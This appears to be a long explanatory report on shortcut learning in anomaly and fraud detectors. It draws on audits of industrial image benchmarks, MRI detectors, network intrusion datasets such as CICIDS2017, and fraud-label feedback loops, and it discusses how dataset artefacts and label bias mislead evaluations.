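All the scores fall by 47, but the threshold stays at 110. A defect now has to add more than 57 to the score to be flagged, so the detector misses the small one. The photographs are better than before, and the small defect is just as visible. The detector ranks the products as well as before, with an AUC of 1 in both cases. With a threshold of 63, it would flag both defects again.

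Kauffmann and colleagues likewise say the detector missed more defects because its scores fell once the fine detail supporting them disappeared. They don't report AUC, so it is unclear how much of the loss a new threshold could have reversed. F1 doesn't show this either, because a threshold low enough to flag every capsule would bring the F1 score for capsules back to 0.90 whether or not the detector still ranked defective capsules above normal ones. Real smoothing also weakens narrow defects such as scratches, an effect the toy example leaves out.

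More noise can also cause problems, according to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement by the researchers' Berlin institute. In the toy example, a worse camera that raised the new grain from 50 to 100 would give every good product a score of 150. The operator would soon notice that the detector was flagging everything, but could more easily mistake a fall in the number of alarms for good news.

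### Why the distance measure matters

The three versions of D2Neighbors differ in the power to which they raise each difference before adding it up. In the earlier example with 50,000 slightly different background pixels, the defect adds 100 to the distance in all three cases, while the background adds 1,000 with absolute differences, 20 with squared differences and 0.008 with fourth powers. Higher powers suppress small differences spread over the whole image, so a detector that uses them should depend less on grain.

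The average losses fit this account, at 0.19 for absolute differences, 0.12 for squares and 0.08 for fourth powers. But almost all of the difference comes from the capsules. The power should matter most for them, because their defects are small and they lie on a rough surface that fills the image with fine noise. In the other four categories, all three versions lost about 0.1 on average. Fourth powers did worst on bottles and toothbrushes, perhaps because they let a few strong edges dominate the score. A higher power therefore helps against weak, widespread noise but doesn't make a detector robust in general.

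PatchCore is better protected against such noise. It passes the image through a network pretrained on general photographs and compares each patch's features with those of stored patches from good products. The anomaly score is the distance between the most unusual patch and its nearest match, so small differences across the background can't add up. PatchCore's F1 score still fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

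Most of that drop came from toothbrushes, where the defects include thin, bent bristles. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's network reacts strongly to the pattern of bristles, and that it no longer picked up the bent ones once antialiasing had weakened them. If so, part of the lost signal came from the defect itself, and the drop was not purely a Clever Hans effect. A detector can fail after the data change even if it relied on the right features.

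### The repair

The researchers then added a blur layer to the input of each detector, which smoothed every image over an area of 11 by 11 pixels. They added it before training, so it blurred the stored images as well as the new ones. In the toy example, this would remove most of the grain from both sets of images, so the change of routine would hardly matter.

With the blur, D2Neighbors' average F1 score fell from 0.94 before the change to 0.93 after it, and PatchCore's fell from 0.97 to 0.96. Both PatchCore scores were higher than its original 0.92. On toothbrushes, PatchCore reached 0.98 after the change, so the smoother images still contained enough information to find the defects.

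Blurring the images was a simple repair, but it required first knowing from the frequency analysis that the detectors were using fine detail as a shortcut. A blur would not stop a detector from relying on a large watermark or on overall brightness, and it could hide a hairline crack. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the blur only against the change of resizing routine, so its success doesn't show that the detectors were robust to other changes.

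An operator who knew about the new routine could also resize the stored photographs the same way, rebuild the detector and set a new threshold. The study doesn't report how well this would have worked. Its result matters most when a supplier or another department changes the data without telling the operator, or when everyone assumes that an improvement must be harmless.

The experiment only simulated deployment, by changing one step in the preparation of benchmark images. The researchers had chosen the five categories because D2Neighbors did well on them, so the 26% is not an estimate for the other ten categories or for a working factory. The original resizing routine was also unusually crude. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, resizing is the main reason their F1 scores for PatchCore differ from those its developers published.

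### New scanners and healthy brains

Hospitals have a similar problem because a detector may receive scans from machines that did not supply its training data. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) tested eight detectors on magnetic resonance scans. They trained the detectors on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people from six scanners and chose each threshold using about 92 scans of patients with various brain lesions. They then applied the detectors with these thresholds to three groups of healthy people.

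All eight detectors in the study wrongly flagged the smallest share of healthy voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in the group whose scans most resembled the training data. PatchCore's false positive rate was 0.03% in that group, 0.5% in a group that probably included unfamiliar scanners, and 1.8% in a group scanned with weaker magnets. The rate for IterMask, which reconstructs hidden parts of the scan, rose from 1.7% in the first group to 14% and 16% in the other two. The rate for ANDi, another reconstruction method, rose much less, from 0.4% to between 0.5% and 0.6%.

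These groups differed in both their scanners and their people. In a separate test, all the detectors flagged more healthy tissue in older people and in men, so Frotscher and colleagues attribute the variation to either the imaging or the people.

A comparison of stroke patients separates these causes somewhat better, because the researchers matched scans from familiar and unfamiliar scanners by lesion size. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is the F1 score calculated over voxels. For the largest lesions, Disyre, which had the best overall results, and ANDi both did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Across lesions of all sizes, Disyre's average score fell from 0.43 to 0.38 and ANDi's from 0.28 to 0.21. PatchCore's stayed at 0.15, but its accuracy was already low on familiar scanners.

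An evaluator who checked only how well PatchCore outlined strokes would therefore think it robust, even though its false positive rate on healthy people varied by a factor of more than 50. The study suggests that detection is weaker partly because the detectors rely on statistical cues specific to a scanner. It didn't trace scores back to such cues, so it is better evidence that detectors fail on unfamiliar equipment than that these cues are the reason.

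### Changes in light and camera position

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, designed a test that can show whether a new threshold would be enough for a factory when its images change. They used photographs of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrank it by 5, 10 or 15% as if the camera had moved back. None of these changes affected whether the product was defective.

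When the images changed, four detectors that compare new images with good ones lost between 9.7 and 34.1 percentage points of AUC. The two with the highest AUC on unchanged images lost the most. CSAD fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD from 96.4% to 62.3%.

Efe and Temizel then calculated AUC separately for each condition, for example only among images that were 40% darker. If a detector still ranks defective products above good ones within each condition, its only problem is that scores shift between conditions. The toy example has this problem too. If half of a factory's cameras used the new routine, a good product photographed the old way would score 100 and a slightly defective one photographed the new way would score 73. No single threshold could separate good products from defective ones, but a separate threshold for each routine would work perfectly.

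This accounted for 23.3 of SALAD's 34.1 lost points, so separate thresholds could recover most of the loss. It accounted for only 6.9 of CSAD's 29.6 lost points. CSAD lost the other 22.7 within the conditions because it had become worse at telling good and defective products apart, which adjusting the threshold cannot fix.

The scores also moved in the opposite direction from the resizing experiment. At the strongest settings, CSAD and SALAD scored most good products higher than the typical defective product in an unchanged image. A factory that kept its old threshold would mainly see false alarms. If it raised the threshold to stop them, it could miss defects in normally lit photographs.

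Efe and Temizel also trained a supervised classifier on good photographs and on copies that an AI image editor had altered to show defects. Its score fell only from 93.2 to 92.5, even though it wasn't trained on darkened or shrunken images. But CSAD and SALAD were more accurate on unchanged images, so a factory with tightly controlled lighting might still prefer one of them. The researchers don't know exactly why the classifier was more robust, and they make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

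Simulated changes can be harsher than real ones. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), PatchCore's AUC fell from 91.6 to 74.4 under simulated disturbances such as noise and blur. On photographs of aircraft-engine blades with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle, it fell only from 71.9 to 70.3. Five other detectors lost between 3 and 11.5 points on the blades. The comparison is imperfect because the products differed and PatchCore already performed poorly on the blades before the changes.

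Real changes in the input data can even improve detection. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, published photographs of eight kinds of product, some taken under altered lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a newer detector on these photographs. Overexposed images raised the two versions' AUC by 0.7 and 1.1 points, while another lighting change lowered it by 5.1 and 1.7. These differences are small, and they are uncertain because each comparison had only 4 to 12 good images per product and the researchers trained each version once.

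### From photographs to payments and network traffic

Kauffmann and colleagues write that extending their analysis to other kinds of data seems straightforward, for example to anomaly detection in time series, but they did not try it. None of the other experiments on changed equipment or lighting used payment or network traffic data either.

The mechanism in the toy example doesn't depend on images, though. Suppose a network monitor records the duration of each connection with random errors, and a detector's threshold allows for the extra distance these errors create. A software update that made the timing exact could lower every score, and some attacks that used to score just above the threshold would fall below it.

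The effect would probably be weaker than in photographs, because small errors can add up across only perhaps a few dozen fields in a payment or flow record, compared with 150,528 values in a photograph. But if one badly scaled field outweighs the others, such as a connection time in milliseconds, correcting its errors could have as large an effect as removing the grain from a photograph.

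## Do intrusion detectors that pass tests work on real networks?

Several intrusion detectors with nearly perfect test results failed when researchers changed the attacks slightly or tried the detectors on another network. Most of these detectors were supervised classifiers, but one was an anomaly detector. The first problem is the test data, because researchers usually have to stage the attacks themselves.

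### How researchers stage an attack

To test an intrusion detector, researchers need recorded traffic with each flow labeled as harmless or part of an attack. Companies seldom share recordings of their own networks because these can expose private data, and even experts may struggle to tell which flows in them are malicious. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, reports that most such datasets contain traffic from a testbed, a laboratory network built to imitate a real one.

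CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is a typical example, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes it as still one of the most used datasets. The institute connected a network of victims to a separate network of attackers over the internet. Software imitated users' everyday activity, such as browsing and email, while the attackers ran ready-made tools or short scripts at planned times. A program called CICFlowMeter then converted the packets into more than 2.8 million flows with about 80 features each. The institute labelled the flows by address and time alone. During a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a server, any flow between an attacker and a victim counted as part of the attack, whatever it contained.

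This makes traffic easy to label, but it ties each attack to the circumstances of the recording. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined traffic from a testbed of internet-connected devices. A single computer had sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories combined. The dataset's creators had also recorded each category in a separate period. A classifier with access to addresses or times can therefore rely on them instead of on signs of an attack.

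Other traces are harder to spot. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. Linux usually starts the counter at 64 and Windows at 128, so the value reveals the sender's operating system and roughly how many routers the packet has crossed. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) report that this value and the protocol together separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset. Neither appears connected to how the attacks work.

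Flood and colleagues also found that every denial-of-service attack in CICIDS2017 targeted the same web page. In 97% of the attack flows, the server's replies totaled within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in the harmless traffic. A detector could score very high by learning the size of that page.

### What the audits found

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) checked CICIDS2017 from the raw packets to the published scores and found that 25.9% of its flows were leftovers from a software mistake. A normal connection under TCP, the protocol behind most internet services, ends only when both sides have sent a closing packet. CICFlowMeter, the software that grouped the packets into flows, ended each flow at the first closing packet. It recorded whatever followed as a new flow, usually just two packets long, with the same label as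 the original. A detector could therefore be scored as having caught an attack when it had flagged only the last packets of a connection.

Many labels were wrong as well. Most flows labelled as attacks in two classes of website attack carried no data from the attacker. The botnet's controller refused two out of three connections from infected computers, but these were still labelled as botnet traffic. The attack in the largest denial-of-service class was ineffective because the tool behind it instructed the server to close each connection instead of keeping it open.

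Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data. They then trained a random forest, a supervised classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected versions. The table shows some of the classes.

| Attack class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
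| Script injection on a website | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slow denial of service (Slowhttptest) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The average F1 score, weighted by class size, was 0.99 on both versions, so anyone who looked only at the average would have seen no difference between them.

Some of the improvement in the small classes' scores after the repair may come from a new shortcut. On the original data, the classifier recognised botnet traffic by its reset packets, which refuse or break off a connection, so it was detecting failed connections. Engelen and colleagues then treated the failed connections as harmless, and the classifier scored 0.99 partly by using the absence of reset packets. The repair worked better for the slow denial-of-service attack, where the classifier began to use the time between packets, which a human analyst would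 also check.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the larger successor to CICIDS2017. They reported many new errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both datasets, and released a rebuilt version. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that two attack classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contained only packets that open or reset a connection, so the attacks never began. *SoK* (2026), a review of how researchers label encrypted traffic, notes that correcting the errors in CICIDS2017 changes the ranking of the detectors tested on it.

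The faults extend beyond one institute's data. Engelen, Flood and colleagues inspected 67 attack classes in five datasets for *Pillars of Sand*, a 2022 conference poster. In 41 classes, at least one kind of fault affected more than half of the flows, and only 10 classes had no faults. In 16 classes, most of the flows contained side effects of how the attacks were staged, which a detector could learn as shortcuts.

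Flood and colleagues' 2024 audit covered more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets. For each class, they trained a random forest on one feature at a time and recorded the best F1 score. A single feature gave an F1 of at least 0.96 in nine of the twelve CICIDS2017 classes they could score this way. Only one of twelve anomaly detection datasets from other fields reached that level.

A single feature can score highly without being a shortcut, since a flood of packets really does look different from normal traffic. But the best features often had little to do with the attack. One was the amount of data that the sender's computer offers to accept at the start of a connection. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this feature identified the floods from one attack tool almost perfectly, but a random forest using it recognised none of the same tool's floods in CICIDS2017.

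Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 research papers that relied on these datasets and re-examined four methods in detail. One was LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks using ten features from each of a flow's first packets. A random forest with only three features per flow matched its F1 score of 0.997. The test was therefore too easy to show any benefit from LUCID's complexity, but this doesn't mean that LUCID is a bad detector.

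Another was CADE, a method for detecting kinds of traffic that a model did not see in training. Its developers had left the timestamp among its features, although each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 took place within a short period, so a model could identify an attack by its time. When Flood and colleagues removed the timestamp, CADE's F1 score on one unseen attack fell from 0.9999 to 0.05. On corrected data without timestamps, however, CADE scored above 0.99 on two of the three unseen attacks and 0 on the third, so part of the drop came from errors in the data. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that CADE's performance suffers badly in every setting except the original one.

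Even a corrected dataset can be too repetitive for a fair test. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* started from corrected CICIDS2017 data and removed exact duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in the corrected version by Engelen and colleagues. If researchers split such data at random into training and test sets, most port scans in the test set probably have an exact copy in the training set, so a model can pass the test by memorizing flows.

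Labels based on known addresses can also fail when a recording contains no encrypted connections to those addresses. This was true of 20 of the 62 recordings that *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) used with the label Cobalt Strike, a tool that attackers use to control computers they have broken into. The best detector in the study had an F1 score of 0.878, but a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.711.

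### Heartbleed: a perfect score on three attacks

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) took published models with excellent results and tested them on new or altered traffic. To decide what to alter, they approximated each model with a small decision tree that people can read.

One of the models was a random forest trained on CICIDS2017 to recognise 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The attacker sends a short message but greatly overstates its length, and a vulnerable server replies with that many bytes, including private data from its memory. On the test data, the random forest had perfect precision and recall for this attack.

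In the original recordings, the attacker kept the connection open between messages, so the total time between the server's packets was unusually long. When Jacobs and colleagues staged 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data, the classifier recognised none of them.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The test data contained only three Heartbleed flows, and a classifier that catches 37% of such attacks would still catch all three in about one test out of 20. The whole dataset has only 11 of these flows, and in eight of them the attacker sent the same number of bytes. The 1,000 new attacks all repeat a single variation. The experiment shows that one ordinary change to an attack was enough to hide it, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would escape.

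A simplified explanation can also mislead. The first rule in the decision tree labelled a flow as Heartbleed if the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. That feature is relevant because the attack makes the server send too much data. The new attacks had similarly large packets, so this rule alone would have caught them. The random forest must have relied on other features too, probably including the long gaps.

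### A packet field that revealed the testbed

nPrintML, another supervised classifier, uses the individual bits in the headers of a flow's first five packets as its features, 4,480 in all. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CICIDS2017. Jacobs and colleagues found that it separated harmless traffic from attacks mainly by bits of the time-to-live value. The attacks came from outside the victims' network and the harmless traffic from inside, and the attackers' operating systems also left their mark on the value.

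When a packet's time-to-live is represented as single bits, a difference of one router is very easy to detect. A Linux packet starts with a time-to-live of 64, or 01000000 in binary. The first router lowers it to 63, or 00111111, which changes seven of the eight bits.

Removing the time-to-live value did not stop the model from relying on shortcuts. The researchers blanked out that field and other prominent ones step by step, retraining the model as they went. With only the optional settings in the TCP header left, it still had an F1 score of 0.990. In a dataset with thousands of features and little variety, a model that loses one shortcut can usually find another.

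Jacobs and colleagues then tried the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They labeled the traffic with Suricata, an intrusion detection system based mainly on handwritten rules, and sampled a similar number of flows from each class.

| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 |
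| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 |

The model did not identify any denial-of-service flows. It had learned to recognise port scans by the absence of a second packet, because most scans in its training data had only one. On campus, most scanners sent a second packet to reset the connection, so this shortcut failed too.

If Jacobs and colleagues' table is right, the model would have raised an alarm for most of the denial-of-service attacks, but mislabelled them as port scans. This conflicts with their statement that it classified most of the traffic as harmless. The model correctly identified 14.3% of the 1,366 port scans, or about 195. Its precision on port scans was 12%, so it must have labelled about 1,630 flows as port scans. At most 260 of these were harmless, because it labelled about 80% of the harmless flows correctly. More than 1,100 must therefore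 have been denial-of-service flows. Floods made up of single packets would match the model's rule for port scans, which may explain the confusion.

This makes the model somewhat better at detecting attacks than a recall of zero suggests, but hardly more useful, because it also flagged about one in five harmless flows. A campus network has far too many flows for analysts to check that many alerts. The labels are also uncertain, since "harmless" means only that Suricata raised no alert, and the denial-of-service flows are those that matched its rules. These attacks may differ in kind from those in CICIDS2017.

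### Kitsune: an anomaly detector that measured volume

Staged data can also make an anomaly detector trained only on harmless traffic look better than it is, because the attacks may stand out far more than they would on a real network.

Kitsune is an anomaly detector built from several autoencoders that computes 115 features for each packet. Its developers tested it on a staged outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them to flood other computers with traffic. The recording lasts about two hours and contains roughly 120,000 packets from before the attack and 640,000 from during it. They trained Kitsune on the first 50 minutes, which were harmless. Its highest score for harmless traffic was about 6.9, and scores during the attack reached 14.

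Earlier researchers had compared Kitsune with a much simpler method on the same recording. The simpler method counted the packets in each ten-second window and flagged any window whose count was far outside the usual range. It had an AUC of 0.998, against 0.968 for Kitsune. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall was 99.6%, against 88.2% for Kitsune. The researchers also noticed that all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began, which suggests that the recording did not accurately represent a network under attack.

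Jacobs and colleagues followed up on this criticism and found that Kitsune, too, relied mainly on packet volume. Its 115 features are 23 statistics computed over five time windows, and all depend on a running count of packets. A jump in volume therefore affects many features at once, and the effects add up in the reconstruction error. During the attack, infected devices sent so many requests in search of other devices that the packet rate rose to about six times normal.

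The researchers spread these requests out over time to keep the rate below limits ranging from 10 to 90 packets per second, then ran Kitsune again. As the rate fell, the requests' scores fell into the range for harmless traffic. Some harmless packets got unusually high scores, perhaps because the altered attack traffic had changed the running counts.

Volume is less of a shortcut than a time-to-live value, because infected devices really do send floods of packets and a detector should react to them. But Kitsune had far more information than a packet count and gained nothing from it on this recording, and it missed a slower version of the same attack. Jacobs and colleagues stress that this result concerns Mirai and doesn't show that Kitsune would miss other attacks. They also say that their few cases don't represent the field, since they could examine only models whose code and data were public.

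### Timestamps in a 2026 dataset

The same problems appear in newer data. Roy and Minu trained four supervised classifiers on a dataset with 3.6 million flows, 126 recordings of attack experiments and a large body of purely harmless traffic. They compared several sets of features, including one that contained only the behaviour of each flow, such as its duration, packet sizes and timing, and another that added the flow's date and time. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic, in percent.

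| Classifier | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 92.58 | 99.28 |
| Random forest | 92.59 | 97.37 |
| Neural network | 92.55 | 84.07 |
| Linear classifier | 90.62 | 90.62 |

Decision trees can isolate the period of one attack and then detect suspicious behaviour within it. A linear classifier can only score later flows as more or less suspicious than earlier ones, which doesn't help when attacks occur in scattered periods. The neural network got worse, mainly because it missed many denial-of-service flows, and its results varied widely between runs.

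The gain from 92.58% to 99.28% is uncertain by itself because Roy and Minu repeated each experiment only three times, and the first figure has a standard deviation of 8.18 points. The evidence is much clearer for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker secretly routes other devices' traffic through its own machine. LightGBM's recall for this attack was 35.7% on behaviour alone and 99.5% with timestamps, and both figures varied by less than half a point between runs.

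LightGBM made these gains even though no recording contributed flows to both the training and test data. Keeping recordings apart is a standard precaution against memorising details of one session, but it did not stop the model from using the timestamps. Suppose researchers recorded one attack eight times on the same day, trained a model on six of the recordings and tested it on the other two. The test recordings would be new to the model, but they would have the same date as the training recordings. Splitting the data by date would not give a fair test either, because the training data would then contain no examples of that attack. Researchers have to remove the timestamps or record each kind of attack on several occasions, mixed with harmless traffic.

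Roy and Minu divided the flows at random and found that LightGBM's recall for attacks rose by up to 14 points, from 79.7% to 93.7% when the features excluded addresses, while the average F1 score barely changed. When the features described only behaviour, recall rose by 5 points, but precision fell from 86.8% to 73.4% and the average F1 score fell by almost 4 points. Random splitting therefore inflated recall without making the classifier look better overall, so recall alone would give much too favourable an impression.

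Quiet attacks were the hardest to detect. In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through a series of ordinary-looking name lookups. The recordings for this category contained 1,611 such flows among more than a million harmless ones. Using all features except timestamps, three of the four classifiers had a recall of 27.78%, and the linear one detected none of the beaconing flows. Using only behavioural features, all four had a recall of zero.

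Roy and Minu conclude that the three classifiers had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the smaller feature set also leaves out ports and protocol details. They tested a set that excluded only the addresses and other host identifiers, but don't report recall for beaconing with that set. The result may also rest on very few cases, because three quite different classifiers produced exactly the same average, which would fit recalls of 25%, 25% and 33% in the three runs.

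Beaconing, like data smuggling through name lookups, is a collective anomaly, so a detector would probably have to look for regular patterns across many flows. Roy and Minu recommend this approach but did not try it.

Other attacks were easy to detect without any obvious shortcut. Using behaviour alone, LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network caught more than 99.8% of denial-of-service floods, network scans and attacks on databases. These attacks produce distinctive traffic patterns, partly because of what they are meant to do, so the result could well hold on other networks. Roy and Minu could not check this because nearly all of these attacks came from one machine on one testbed.

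### Detectors on working networks

There is much less published evidence from networks in everyday use than from testbeds. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attribute both the lack of real deployments and the repeated use of the same outdated datasets to the cost of labelling traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s, despite years of research. The reasons they give include the lack of good test data, the serious consequences of errors and the difficulty of explaining a model's alerts.

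They also point out that every network has its own users, equipment and connections, so the same attack can look different on each of them. A fall in performance on a new network therefore doesn't prove that a detector had learned a shortcut. The campus test of nPrintML is more informative than most because the researchers had already identified the packet fields the model relied on, and could explain at least its failure on port scans. However, the test covered only one model on one network for half a day.

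Because of this variety, a good result on one company's network is only limited evidence that a detector will work on another's. The detector may depend on local details that the second network doesn't share. It may even stop working on the first network when the equipment changes, as the product detectors did when the researchers changed the image resizing routine.

### Attackers who find the shortcut

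A shortcut also gives attackers a chance to hide. If a detector relies on a feature that the attack doesn't need, an attacker who controls that feature can make it look normal and still carry out the attack.

Flood and colleagues tested this idea on UNSW-NB15, a dataset other researchers had used to evaluate a method called AJSMA. AJSMA uses a neural network's internal calculations to find small changes that make an attack look harmless. It always fooled the network it had access to, but the same changes fooled other neural networks only 79% of the time and decision trees 17% of the time. Flood and colleagues instead gave the attack flows normal values in the few fields where the testbed had made attacks easy to recognize. This fooled every model they tried, every time, without access to any model's internal calculations.

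The experiment was easier than a real attack. The researchers changed numbers in a table of flows without sending any packets. One change switched the protocol, which would stop many real attacks from working, although the rules of the original AJSMA evaluation allowed it. The perfect result therefore measures how much the models depended on the telltale fields, not how easily an intruder could get into a network. An attacker would also have to know or guess which fields matter. That is easier when a detector was trained on a public dataset, because anyone can download the data and look for the same shortcuts.

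Attackers sometimes get past a detector's shortcut without knowing it exists. The scanners on the Santa Barbara campus sent a second packet to avoid triggering a standard protection against floods of connection requests. That packet also removed the only sign nPrintML used to detect port scans.

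## What can hidden dependencies do in fraud detection?

A bank trains its fraud model on its own records of past fraud, which depend partly on what earlier rules and models caught. A shortcut in the model can therefore fail when thieves change their habits, and it can also distort the labels used to train the next model. Most of the evidence concerns supervised classifiers. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes these as by far the most popular methods in the field.

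### How payments get their labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the same five-layer system as the Fraud Detection Handbook and explain in more detail how it learns which payments were fraudulent.

The first labels to arrive are investigators' verdicts on alerts. In their experiments, the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One dataset contained 54 million online payments over ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day, so investigators would see only a tiny, highly suspicious fraction of the payments.

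Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a payment, which can lead to a chargeback (a reversal of the payment). These labels arrive late because some people are slow to check their statements and the paperwork takes time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a working system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

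If nobody disputes a remaining payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine by default and adds it to the training data. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed therefore becomes a training example of honest behaviour.

In this design, the model scores a payment after it goes through, so an investigator can discover a false alarm with a phone call. A system that blocks payments loses that information. *SR-Fraud* (2026) points out that missed frauds show up later among completed payments, but nobody learns whether a blocked payment was legitimate.

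Language models may soon produce some of these labels. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, on 60 simulated payments that were hard for a classifier to judge. The agent overruled the classifier on eight payments, clearing all of them as genuine, but six were fraudulent. A bank that used the agent's verdicts as training labels would record those six frauds as genuine. Half of the sample was fraudulent by design, so these results don't give an error rate for real use.

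### Which features could be shortcuts?

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed one likely shortcut before running their experiments. Thieves often use a stolen card several times, so a classifier tested on old records could detect later frauds by memorising the card's number. In practice, the bank blocks the card after detecting the first fraud, so most of those easy detections would never occur.

Other features could become shortcuts in similar ways. The examples in the table are invented.

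| Feature | Why it might predict fraud in old records | What might break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | One ring spends stolen money at a single shop | The ring moves to another shop |
| Device | The ring uses one model of phone | The ring buys new phones |
| Region | A data breach exposed cards from one city | Thieves buy card numbers from elsewhere |
| Account age | Thieves opened many accounts in the same week | Thieves let accounts age before using them |

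All four features can also help detect fraud for legitimate reasons. A shop with weak security may attract thieves for years, and a new account gives the bank little history to compare with. A high weight on one of them is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut.

A fraud model can also depend on an earlier blocking rule, which is less obvious. Suppose a bank refuses all large online payments from one country. Its records then contain only small, mostly honest payments from that country, so the next model learns to give payments from there low fraud scores. Investigators later delete the rule because it blocks too many honest customers. Large fraudulent payments from that country can now get through, and the model still gives them low scores.

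Deleting a suspicious field may not help if other fields contain the same information. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024), removing sensitive attributes such as gender from fraud models built on synthetic data did not make the models fairer, probably because correlated features acted as substitutes.

### A fraud ring buys new phones

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent. One ring commits 120 of these frauds, always using the same unusual type of phone, and honest customers make another 80 payments a day with that type. Model A flags every payment from this type of phone. Model B flags the 200 payments that differ most from each cardholder's usual spending. The ring then switches to a common type of phone but spends the stolen money as before.

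| | Flagged | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old phones | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Model B, old phones | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Model A, new phones | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Model B, new phones | 200 | 90 | 110 |

Model A would do better in any fair test on records from before the switch, with a recall of 60% against 45%. After the switch, it misses every fraud and flags only honest owners of the old phone. A real model would combine many features, so it would lose less recall, but it would still lose the part that came from the phone.

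An anomaly detector could fail in the same way. Only 0.2% of payments come from the old phone, and the detector could score them as more anomalous just because the phone is rare.

### Does retraining fix the problem?

Retraining can fix the shortcut if the bank learns of the missed frauds without the model's help. In the example, many cardholders would notice the ring's purchases and dispute them. After a few weeks, the bank would have thousands of confirmed frauds from common phones, and a retrained model would give the old phone much less weight. The bank would lose money in the meantime.

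The problem gets worse if confirmed frauds come mainly from cases the model selected. Let p be the true share of frauds among some kind of case, and c the share of those frauds that anyone confirms. The fraud rate in the labels is then c × p. If c is the same for every kind of case, the labels understate fraud by the same proportion for each, and the riskiest kinds still look riskiest. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without a fraud label as unverified and assumes that c is constant when estimating how many frauds the labels miss.

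A fraud detector that relies on a shortcut, such as the age of a phone, can bias the labels used to train the next model. Suppose 1% of payments from both old and new phones are fraudulent, but the model mostly flags payments from old phones for investigation, so the bank confirms 90% of the frauds on old phones and 30% of those on new ones. The labels will show fraud rates of 0.9% and 0.3%, and the next model will learn that old phones are three times as risky. If the bank then checks only payments from old phones and no victim reports the other frauds, new phones will appear to have no fraud at all.

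An insurer usually learns of a fraud only by investigating the claim, which is less often the case with card payments. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk and never those with the lowest. It warns that this can lead to inconsistent learning, meaning the model may not approach the true pattern of fraud however many claims arrive.

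*Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, shows how one-sided such records can be. In one task, a risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them. Of those 203, 199 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 couriers it never deactivated. Deactivation was therefore strong evidence of theft, but a courier who had been warned and not deactivated was still more likely than not to be a thief. These figures describe a benchmark task, not a typical delivery company.

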